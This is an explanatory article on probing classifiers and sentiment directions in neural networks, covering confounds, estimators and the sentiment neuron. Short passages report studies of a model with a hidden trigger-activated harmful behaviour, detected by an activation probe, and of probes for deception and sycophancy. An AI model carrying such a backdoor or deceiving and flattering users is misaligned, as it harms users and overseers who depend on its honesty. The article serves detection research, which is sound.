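# Representations in neural networks that a single probe does not reveal

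## What does it mean for a network to hold more than a probe reads?

A probe is a small classifier that reads one attribute of an input, such as positive or negative sentiment, from the internal activity of a neural network. To build one, researchers run a language model on a few thousand film reviews, for example, record the intermediate numbers it computes, and train the classifier to predict from them whether each review is positive or negative. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method back to work on word representations in 2015. It has since become one of the most common tools for studying what networks represent. When a probe succeeds, researchers usually say that the network "encodes" the attribute. That may well be right, but the probe doesn't show how much more the network encodes about the same subject, such as how strong the feeling is, whose it is, what it is about,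 or something nobody has named.

A reader of the sentence "The acting was superb, but I left the cinema furious at the ending" learns that the overall verdict is mixed, that the admiration is warm and the anger strong, that the admiration is for the acting and the anger is at the ending, that both feelings belong to the speaker, and that the mood changes at "but". *Towards Semantic Integration of Opinions* (Negi, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) divides an opinion into ten components, including its polarity, intensity, target, holder, reason and any qualifier that limits whom it applies to. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems scored each aspect of a sentence from 1 to 9 for both valence (how positive or negative a feeling is) and arousal (how intense or calm it is). On that scale the acting would get a high valence, and the ending a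 low valence with high arousal.

A positive/negative probe returns one number for the whole sentence, so different sentences can get the same score. For example, a score slightly below zero could come from a bored review of a dull film or from a review that mixes strong praise with strong criticism.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is often several thousand numbers long. In the standard design, each layer adds its results to the list it receives, so information from an early layer can persist to a late one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in detail.

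Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes three shorter lists of numbers from the activation at each token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current token with the keys at that token and the earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much each token's value contributes to the mixture that the head adds, after a further linear step, to the current activation. This matters for probing because information can stay at the token where it arose until a later query matches its key. For example, the activations after "superb" need not all contain the admiration for the acting.

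An activation of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and the projection of an activation onto the direction is its position along the line. For example, the projection of the activation (2, −1, 4) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one, is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 + 4 × 0 = 0.4. The 4, the largest number in the activation, contributes nothing. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the length of the activation, here about 4.6, which gives 0.09 on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). Researchers also use it to compare two directions.

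Several directions span a subspace, as two directions span a plane. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), a study of how models choose between "a" and "an", warns that information a linear method can read may be spread over a low-dimensional subspace rather than in a single direction.

A two-way linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation values plus a constant, score = w · h + b, and classifies the activation as positive when the score is above zero. The probe reads only the projection onto the direction defined by the weights w and ignores everything perpendicular to it. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also read curved or combined patterns.

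A probe's score, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's hypothetical example, is high or low only relative to a baseline. Chance is not always 50 per cent; if 80 per cent of the reviews in a dataset are positive, a classifier that always answers "positive" scores 80 per cent. Probes also recover a fair amount of information from networks with random weights. A probe may also score well by memorising, so in 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting that score from the real one. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to do well on this measure and nonlinear probes badly.

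AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Even a near-perfect AUC does not show that a probe has found the only direction that separates the examples. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. The experimenters took the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, then projected activations from new prompts onto it. This separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUC above 0.99. They explained that the two groups lie so far apart that many directions would separate them.

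Probes only read. Three further methods change the activations and observe what happens to the output:

- Ablation removes a component or a direction from the activations to see how behaviour changes. For a direction w, the experimenter replaces each activation h with h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w, after which a probe along w gives the same reading for every input.
- Activation patching runs the network on two inputs that differ in the attribute and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. If the output shifts towards what the first input would have produced, the copied part carries information that the network uses.
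- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs. If a sentiment direction makes the generated text more favourable, the direction influences the output, though it may have altered other things on the way.

### Present, readable, used

Saying that a network "encodes" sentiment can mean that its activations contain information about sentiment, that a given probe can extract that information, or that the network uses it to compute its output. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

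Saying that a language model's activations contain information about the prompt is a weak claim, and it is almost always true. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard conditions on architecture and training, different prompts almost surely give different final activations at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between these activations is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of parameters always separates the two prompts. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of landing in that set, and gradient descent does not move the parameters into it. In billions of comparisons across six models, no two prompts gave the same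 activations. One can still build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two words identical embeddings, and rounding the numbers (quantisation) can break the guarantee.

So the last activation for the film sentence determines the sentence and everything that follows from its wording, including how often the letter "e" occurs, but this doesn't make the sentence easy to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts from the activations at every position of a layer. They try candidate tokens one position at a time, running the model on each until the result matches the recorded activation. This requires a copy of the model and a search through its vocabulary. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise states that a single correct answer exists and that the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently.

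Readability therefore has to be relative to a reader. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give an extreme case, a representation that assigns each sentence its own integer. In Shannon's sense it carries as much information about any attribute as a language model's representation of the sentence does, because Shannon's measure allows unlimited work in extracting it. Their alternative fixes a family V of probes. Write H_V(Y) for the lowest average log loss that a probe in V can reach on attribute Y without the representation R, and H_V(Y | R) for the lowest it can reach with R. The usable information is then

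I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

V-information equals Shannon's mutual information when V, the set of allowed probes, contains every function. If V contains only linear probes, it measures how much the representation improves a linear probe's predictions. Computation can increase V-information even though it cannot create information about the input, just as decrypting a document makes its topic easier to see.

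If the probe family V is too small, it misses information the network holds, but if V is too large, a probe can compute the attribute itself, and the result then reflects the probe more than the network. The exact definition of the attribute also matters. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linear readability is only well defined for a particular model, place in the model, attribute and dataset. In their example, a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white pieces reached 62–75 per cent accuracy, while linear probes for the current player's pieces versus the opponent's reached 99 per cent.

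A probe can read an attribute from a network's activations even when the network doesn't use what the probe reads. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe a simple case in which an activation has two parts, the attribute is readable from one, and the later layers take their input only from the other. Something similar happens in practice. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a linear method recovered which broader category a word belongs to in all four models studied, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions it found often had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions.

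*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

Information must be present in a network for a probe to read it or for the network to use it, but a probe may read information that the network does not use, or miss information that it does. Interventions can also miss information that the network uses. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour after an ablation does not show that the information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy or reach the same output by another route.

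### Three ways to miss a representation

A valence probe that works well on film reviews can still miss information that the network holds. That information may concern an attribute other than valence, or it may be valence stored elsewhere in the network, for another entity, or in a form that the probe cannot read.

The most common case is an attribute that nobody has probed for. A probe needs labels, and Belinkov notes that this limits research to existing annotated datasets, often in English, and to properties that someone already expected to matter. When Negi and colleagues checked existing opinion datasets against their ten components, none had labels for all of them. Someone who wanted to probe for the reason behind the anger at the ending would first have to annotate text. Sentiment is only one part of emotion, and work on emotion vectors, which are directions for particular emotions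 such as anger or joy, starts from longer lists of labels.

A probe trained on the right labels will still miss an attribute that is stored somewhere the probe doesn't read. Researchers often probe the last token, where the network predicts what comes next, but in the sentence about the film, the valence of the acting may be readable only at "superb", several tokens earlier. The layer also matters. Lee and colleagues report that for sentiment, both probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. A probe may also pick up the attribute for only one entity. In "My sister adored it, I wanted my money back", two people have opposite feelings about one film, and a probe that has learned the speaker's valence may not detect the sister's. Success in one place also doesn't show that the attribute is represented only there. Barez and colleagues make this point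 about refusal, the tendency of a chat model to decline a request. A single direction can steer refusal, but other structures that also affect it may remain unidentified.

A probe can also miss information because of the form in which the network stores it. Suppose a network stores valence along one direction, with fury at −3, mild annoyance at −1, mild pleasure at +1 and delight at +3. The distance from zero then gives the strength of feeling. But no linear probe on that direction can separate strong feelings from mild ones, because the strong ones lie at both ends. A nonlinear probe that squares the value can, but we can't tell from its score alone whether the network represents strength or the probe computed it from valence. To find out, we would have to test whether later layers respond to the distance from zero. Real networks do store some things in shapes other than lines. Lee and colleagues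 give the example of days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

Depending on why a probe failed, the remedy may be new labels or a search without labels, other positions and entities, or another kind of probe. A low score does not show which remedy is needed. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a review of research on the language model BERT, cites a warning that a pattern may be present even when a probing classifier does not observe it.

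### When would nothing remain?

After a probe has decoded one attribute from an activation, other information is nearly always still present, because the activation determines the entire text. This justifies saying that more remains if the claim is only about presence, but that claim is not very interesting.

One good example is enough to show that more remains readable in a representation. Conditional probing, a method from Hewitt and colleagues, can provide one. It trains one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the representation, and the difference in performance measures what the representation adds. If the baseline is the valence reading, any gain in predicting the target of the anger, for example, comes from information that valence did not supply. Showing that nothing more remains is much harder, because finding no gain for some attributes gives little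 evidence about the attributes that weren't tested.

Examining what the network uses offers the best hope of establishing that nothing remains beyond what a probe reads. Li and colleagues call an internal model causally complete if its value alone fixes the network's output. They think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete model of the world inside a system like ChatGPT. Even the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracks the sentiment of product reviews, is far from complete. Forcing its value changes the tone of the generated text but does not generally determine the next character, which also depends on spelling. Li and colleagues also give a weaker definition, which is more useful here because it concerns only a chosen aspect of the output, such as whether a continuation is favourable.

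We can test that version by comparing the film sentence with one that swaps the verdicts: "The ending was superb, but I left the cinema furious at the acting." We add "The actors were" to each and let the model continue. If the valence probe gives both sentences the same reading, but the model describes the actors favourably after the first and unfavourably after the second, it must have used more than the overall valence reading.

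## Why does a probe miss attributes it was not trained on?

A valence probe can give two sentences the same score even when the model treats them differently, because the probe's direction depends only on what separates the positive training texts from the negative ones. If arousal doesn't differ between the two groups, the probe doesn't respond to it, and if it does differ, the valence score partly reflects arousal.

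### The mean-difference direction

The simplest way to find a direction for valence is to average the activations of the positive texts, average those of the negative texts, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose that the activation for a text is

h = v·u₁ + a·u₂ + noise,

where v is the valence, +1 or −1, a is the arousal on a scale centred on zero, and u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular directions of length one. The noise stands for everything else about the text and averages to zero in both groups. Write E[a | v = +1] for the mean arousal of the positive texts. Their activations average u₁ + E[a | v = +1]·u₂, those of the negative texts average −u₁ + E[a | v = −1]·u₂, and the difference is

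w = 2u₁ + (E[a | v = +1] − E[a | v = −1])·u₂.

If valence and arousal are independent, the two means are equal and w is just 2u₁. A furious review and a bored one then get the same score, apart from noise, however much the activations vary with arousal. Even if a ranged from −10 to +10 and dominated the activation, the probe could still classify every review correctly without detecting arousal.

Now suppose that the positive reviews in the dataset tend to be excited and the negative ones flat, with mean arousals of +0.5 and −0.5. The difference becomes w = 2u₁ + u₂. Its length is √5, or about 2.24, so its cosine similarity to the true valence direction is 2/2.24 = 0.89, and to the arousal direction 0.45. Leaving out the noise, the score changes from 2v to 2v + a:

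| Review | Valence | Arousal | Score, independent data | Score, correlated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrilled | +1 | +1 | 2 | 3 |
| Quietly content | +1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Furious | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Bored | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

All four reviews still have scores on the correct side of zero, so the problem doesn't show up in the probe's accuracy. But anyone who used the score to measure how positive a review is would conclude that the bored reviewer disliked the film more than the furious one. Steering has the same problem, since adding w to the activations raises arousal along with valence. Researchers can prevent this by balancing arousal across the two groups, but only if they have thought of arousal and can label it.

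### More classes and other estimators

Two classes have two means, and so only one difference between them. K classes have K means, but the deviations of these means from their average sum to zero. The last deviation therefore follows from the others, and the deviations span at most K − 1 dimensions. Labels for positive, neutral and negative can give at most two dimensions, and ten emotion labels at most nine, whatever the network contains.

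The number of dimensions a set of probes spans can reflect the number of probes rather than the structure of the model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six linear probes on the language model OLMo-2 1B, one for each category of a psychological theory of morality, such as care or loyalty. After centring, the six directions spanned five dimensions at every layer. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, five is the maximum for six centred directions, and six random directions would reach it too. Researchers can find more directions from a single label, such as valence, by erasing the first direction and training again, but these also predict valence and may not include arousal.

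Many probes use logistic regression instead of the mean difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the mean difference depends only on the centres of the two classes, while logistic regression adjusts its weights to classify all the training activations. This would help in the example above, because arousal varies a lot within each group and any weight on u₂ makes the scores more scattered. Suppose the noise has variance 0.1 along each direction and arousal adds 0.9 along u₂. For normally distributed data, the best linear classifier divides each component of w by the variance within the groups, which gives 2/0.1 = 20 for u₁ and 1/1 = 1 for u₂. The probe's cosine similarity to the true valence direction rises from 0.89 to 0.999, so it measures valence more purely but barely responds to arousal.

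Logistic regression can find the truth direction less accurately than the mean difference does when another attribute's direction isn't perpendicular to it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case where the direction for truth partly overlaps the direction for an unrelated attribute. As an illustration, suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and the other attribute along (0.6, 0.8), and each is independently +1 or −1. The mean difference recovers (1, 0) exactly, but true statements then score either 1.6 or 0.4 depending on the other attribute. Logistic regression moves towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, here (0.8, −0.6). Every true statement scores 0.8 there, so the separation is cleaner, but that direction's cosine similarity to the truth direction is only 0.8.

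Marks and Tegmark found that, in LLaMA-2 models, mean-difference probes classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and the mean-difference directions had more effect on the output. These results don't always hold. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better for detection and the mean difference was better for steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), which they attribute partly to the data. The two methods can also find quite different directions. For Reblitz-Richardson's moral categories, the cosine similarity between their directions was 0.67 to 0.72 on the same texts. With only 32 training pairs per category and 2,048 numbers in each activation,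 many different directions would have separated the training examples.

### What the dataset puts into a direction

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, note that the mean difference mixes every property that systematically differs between the classes into one direction. Researchers therefore often use contrast pairs, which are texts that match except in the attribute of interest, such as "The acting was superb" and "The acting was dull". The topic, tense and sentence structure cancel in the subtraction. This removes them as confounds, but the resulting direction then contains no information about what the feeling is directed at. Arousal doesn't cancel, because "superb" conveys more excitement than "dull".

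Wording can reveal the label more directly. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the system prompt describes the assistant as either honest or deceptive, and the same unfinished fact follows in both cases. They train the probe only on the tokens of the fact, since the words "honest" and "deceptive" would make the task trivial, but attention can still carry information about those words to the later tokens. A sycophancy probe could learn to detect agreement instead of sycophancy, so 29 per cent of their non-sycophantic examples are replies that agree with a user who is right. A probe that detected only agreement would misclassify these. A held-out sample from the same dataset contains the same correlations as the training data, so they base their conclusions mainly on tests with other datasets.

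The probability of the text can confound a probe for truth. For statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability assigned by LLaMA-2-70B. When they inserted "not", the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to the right country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained only on the plain statements might therefore be detecting probability. Training on both sets makes the opposite correlations counteract each other, much as balancing arousal removes the u₂ term from w.

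Some confounds may also appear only when the context changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B, using correct and incorrect answers to yes/no questions with no preceding conversation. When they then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers, false answers to new questions scored as more factual than true ones. The researchers suggest that the direction may have tracked which answer the model treated as appropriate, which is nearly always the true one in ordinary contexts. Adding opposite-day examples to the training data produced a direction that this prompt did not reverse. But after a long conversation about the model's own consciousness, even that direction reversed on questions about the subject, while its readings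 for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

Using the same neutral texts for every probe can also make the directions for unrelated concepts look similar. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six unrelated concepts, including sentiment, tense and topic. Their directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.53 when all the probes used the same 40 neutral statements, but only 0.013 when each text had its own matched neutral twin. The six moral categories, also with matched twins, had a mean similarity of about 0.26, so they do seem to share something. It could be morality, but moral statements also tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate the two.

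A probe trained on closely matched pairs can do worse on other examples than one trained on looser pairs, contrary to what Ribeiro and colleagues expected. They took correct programs and introduced a single fault into each, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus. A direction fitted to these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3 per cent accuracy. But when the task was to pick the correct program out of four on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, its accuracy was 19.6 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A direction fitted to the benchmark's own correct and failed programs reached 56.7 per cent. Part of the shortfall came from choosing the layer on the single-fault pairs, but even at the best layer the single-fault direction reached only 36.8 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for the benchmark direction. On a second benchmark, HumanEval, the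 loss was only about five points. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that the benchmark's failed programs are independent attempts that differ from the correct one in algorithm and structure, so telling them apart is a different problem from spotting one edit. Similarly, a direction learned from pairs like "superb" and "dull" may not carry over to reviews that express disappointment without such words.

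### Simple attributes take up more of the activation

In the algebra above, valence and arousal entered the activation on the same scale. Real networks can represent one attribute much more strongly than another, even when they compute both equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this by training networks on tasks where they knew every attribute the network had to compute.

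Their basic experiment trained a small network with four hidden layers to output two attributes of a list of zeros and ones. The easy attribute was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two were statistically independent, each had its own output, and the trained network got both right on every held-out example. The researchers then used linear regression to predict the last hidden layer's activations from each attribute, and measured the share of the variance in the activations that the attribute explained (the R²). The easy attribute explained over 50 per cent and the hard one around 5 per cent, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on what the results mean for neuroscience.

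The easy attribute explains more of the variance partly because the network learns it first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard attribute first, the gap narrowed, but the easy one still explained more. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard attribute in many ways. It can compute "the sum is odd" through different intermediate steps, and the variance then reflects those steps rather than the final answer. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard attribute first and also counted the variance explained by every pattern of its four inputs.

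Factors other than difficulty also affect how much variance an attribute explains. Attributes present in 10 per cent of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50 per cent. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, attributes that the model had to output earlier usually explained more. In an experiment with artificially generated English sentences, valence, which had three possible values, explained more variance just before the output than tense, which had two. The identity of the nouns explained more than either. So how much variance valence explains can depend on how many values the task gives it.

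These differences matter for any method that looks for the largest patterns in the activations, such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Lampinen and colleagues' basic network still identified the easy attribute perfectly when they kept only the top two components of its activations, but its accuracy on the hard attribute stayed at chance until they kept at least four. A probe trained on labels for the hard attribute would not have this problem. But when the researchers trained new classifiers on the activations, using labels that the two attributes predicted equally well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy attribute if both were highly predictive. So if two attributes are confounded in a dataset, a probe will tend to pick up the one that the network represents more strongly, even if the researcher meant to probe for the other.

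Variance is a poor guide to an attribute's importance. An attribute that is equally often +1 and −1, and moves the activation by c times that value along some direction, contributes c² to the variance. An attribute with ten times the variance of another therefore shifts the activation only about 3.2 times as far, and the next layer can compensate for the smaller shift with weights 3.2 times as large. Consistent with this, adding or subtracting the mean difference for one attribute flipped the network's answers about that attribute and left its other answers unchanged, except when the change was extremely large. The hard attribute needed a smaller change.

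The same caution applies to percentages of explained variance in language models. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports on a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. The whole dictionary explained 99.7 per cent of the variance at the last position of the prompt, and the fifteen entries the researchers interpreted as carrying information about names explained 30.7 per cent. Most of the variance is still uninterpreted, but this doesn't mean that names account for 30.7 per cent of what the model does there.

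Disregarding variance would not help. The basic network had two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its 64-number final activation could affect its answers. The interventions also confirmed that the strongly represented attributes affect these networks' outputs. It is harder to know how far the bias extends to large language models, because the networks were small, the tasks were artificial, and the direction of the bias varied. Ordinary image networks favoured colour, the easiest attribute to learn, but ResNets, whose layers add their results to their input as those of language models do, favoured shape, the hardest. With some training settings, the basic network also slightly favoured the hard attribute. Researchers therefore could not correct the variance that valence explains in a language model by a known factor, and arousal could be more or less prominent than its role in the model's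 output would suggest.

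## How much of sentiment does one neuron or one direction capture?

Researchers reported finding most of a network's representation of sentiment in a single neuron in 2017 and in a single direction in 2023. Both findings accurately describe what the neuron or direction can do, but they are weaker evidence about what the rest of the network lacks.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text (roughly the next character). The training data had no sentiment labels. The network was recurrent, meaning it read one byte at a time and updated a single list of 4,096 numbers, its units or neurons, as a record of the text so far.

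The researchers then trained a logistic regression on this list, taken at the end of each text. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of one-sentence film reviews, the classifier reached 91.8 per cent accuracy, compared with the previous best of 90.2 per cent from an ensemble of 30 models. The classifier put most of its weight on a few units, and one of them separated positive from negative reviews almost by itself. On the longer film reviews of the IMDB dataset, a simple threshold on this unit gave 92.30 per cent accuracy, against 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the model retained. Fixing the unit at +1 while the network generated text also made the reviews positive, and fixing it at −1 made them negative, though some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences.

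The 0.58-point gap shows that the neuron is nearly enough to sort whole reviews into two classes. Finer distinctions may need more than this one neuron. On the version of SST with five levels of sentiment, even all the units together scored 52.9 per cent, slightly below the best earlier system's 53.6.

The gap also doesn't show that the other 4,095 units lack sentiment, and Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that they have plenty. Using the original network, they trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone:

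| Units given to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving the neuron out lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on SST accuracy rose slightly. Using it alone lowered accuracy by about three points on the three datasets of short reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone.

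A hundred random neurons can do this, even though most neurons are poor predictors individually, because weak signals add up. Suppose each neuron's average value differs between positive and negative reviews by a quarter of its standard deviation. A threshold on one such neuron classifies about 55 per cent of reviews correctly. If the noise in the neurons is independent, the sum of 100 of them separates the classes by 2.5 standard deviations, ten times as much, and classifies about 89 per cent correctly. Real neurons aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but 89 per cent is close to the sentiment neuron's accuracy on SST.

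Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's input but left the network intact. Their result therefore concerns what a probe can detect. The sentiment neuron may still influence the text the network generates more than the other neurons do.

The re-analysis is also consistent with a single sentiment direction. One neuron is a direction along one of the 4,096 coordinate axes, but a linear classifier on 100 neurons, or on all of them, also uses a single direction. The best direction for sentiment may not line up with any neuron. However, a classifier trained without the sentiment neuron gives it no weight, so that classifier's direction is perpendicular to the neuron's axis. At least two perpendicular directions in this network therefore predict sentiment with high accuracy.

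### A sentiment direction in language models

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of fairly small transformers. They filled a template with either a positive adjective and verb or a negative pair, as in "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and ended it with "This movie is". A model that follows the sentiment should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". From the activations at the adjective, they found a direction in five ways. Three were the mean difference, logistic regression and principal component analysis, which needs no labels. The other two work as follows:

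- K-means, also without labels, sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the line between the cluster centres.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping the activations' positions along it, between a positive and a negative prompt, changes the model's next word as much as possible.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 (DAS and k-means) to 0.99 (mean difference and logistic regression). A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the five are noisy estimates of one direction.

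That direction responds to context as well as to individual words. In "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" is negative along this direction after the first layer and positive by the tenth. Across 27 similar examples, the sign changed in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the method.

To find out whether the direction affects the output, the researchers patched it. For a direction d of length one, they replaced the activation h with

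h + ((h* − h) · d) d,

where h* is the activation from a prompt with the opposite sentiment. This moves h to the position of h* along d and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. They then measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for positive words minus its score for negative ones. On their scale, 0 per cent means no change and 100 per cent means that the difference has the same size but the opposite sign, so 50 per cent leaves the model indifferent.

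They tested the directions on template prompts with new adjectives and on 460 pairs of phrases from SST. The SST phrases included only those that the model, Pythia-1.4B, already classified correctly. The results below are for the best layer in each case:

| What they patched | Template: change in logit difference | Template: predictions flipped | Real reviews: change in logit difference | Real reviews: predictions flipped |
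|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one direction | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 110.4% | 95.5% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 110.2% | 95.5% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
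| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Intervening on the DAS direction reverses every prediction on the template, but on real reviews it leaves the model, on average, with roughly equal scores for positive and negative. Intervening on the directions that an ordinary probe would find flips fewer than one in five predictions on real reviews.

Ablation gave a higher figure. The researchers removed the DAS direction at every token in every layer of Pythia-2.8B and tested the model on SST reviews that contained a comma and that it had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent. Since guessing gives 50, the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76 per cent. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), adds a test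 on the longer IMDB reviews, where accuracy fell from 100 to 57 per cent.

### Is one direction enough?

There is a good case that sentiment lies along a single direction. Five methods, two of which used no labels, found similar directions. A direction fitted to a few dozen adjectives controlled more than half of the predictions on reviews that people had written. If sentiment occupied a plane or a larger subspace, we would expect two or three dimensions to work better than one, but they worked worse on real reviews.

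The agreement between the five methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all used the same adjectives. If the positive adjectives were also more intense than the negative ones, all five directions would partly reflect arousal. The agreement also varies by model. In the 2024 version, the cosine similarity between the DAS and k-means directions was 0.70 or higher in GPT-2 small and 0.82 in Pythia-2.8B, but only 0.55 in Gemma-2B and 0.30 in StableLM-3B.

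The result for two and three dimensions has a more serious problem. A plane can contain the best single direction plus a second one that doesn't affect the output, so the best plane for real reviews can hardly do worse than the best line. The drop from 47.0 to 42.8 per cent must come from the fitting. DAS learned the extra dimensions from template prompts, in which the adjective and verb always agree in sentiment and there is nothing about the acting or the ending. It couldn't learn from them a second dimension that matters only in real reviews. A better comparison would fit one, two and three dimensions to real reviews and test them on others.

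The direction may have much less effect on real reviews than on the template because the model also uses other attributes, such as what the praise is for or how strong it is. There is slight evidence of this even on the template. Tigges and colleagues identified nine attention heads in GPT-2 small that account for most of the model's performance there. Patching this circuit at the adjective and verb along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3 per cent of predictions, while patching it along all directions flipped 97 per cent. Some of what the heads use therefore lies outside the fitted direction, though it could be valence that the fit missed.

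The direction may also be too specific to the template. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit, and the results for extra dimensions suggest that it did. But the single DAS direction still did better on real reviews than the simpler methods, so overfitting doesn't explain everything.

The effect of patching also depends on the layer. Patching worked best on real reviews near the middle of the network, and the table already gives the best layer for each method. But patching only one layer doesn't change anything that attention heads had already copied to other tokens, or that later layers compute from the rest of the activation. The ablation experiment avoids this by covering every layer and token, which may be why its effect looks larger, although the two experiments used different models and measures. Even then, the model kept 12 of its 50 points above chance. The choice of layers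 and tokens can't explain those 12 points, unless the fitted directions were inaccurate in some layers.

### Sentiment at commas and names

OpenAI's post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) gave an early sign that networks update sentiment at neutral words. It describes how the sentiment neuron in the Amazon review network responded to "99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". The neuron's activation moved in the negative direction after "lost" and moved further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral.

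That network kept its record in a single list of numbers, which the most recent words could dominate. Donnelly and Roegiest found that adding "Wonderful" to the end of each SST review reduced their classifier's accuracy from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, and adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16 per cent. A classifier trained on the average of the network's states over the whole text was hardly affected.

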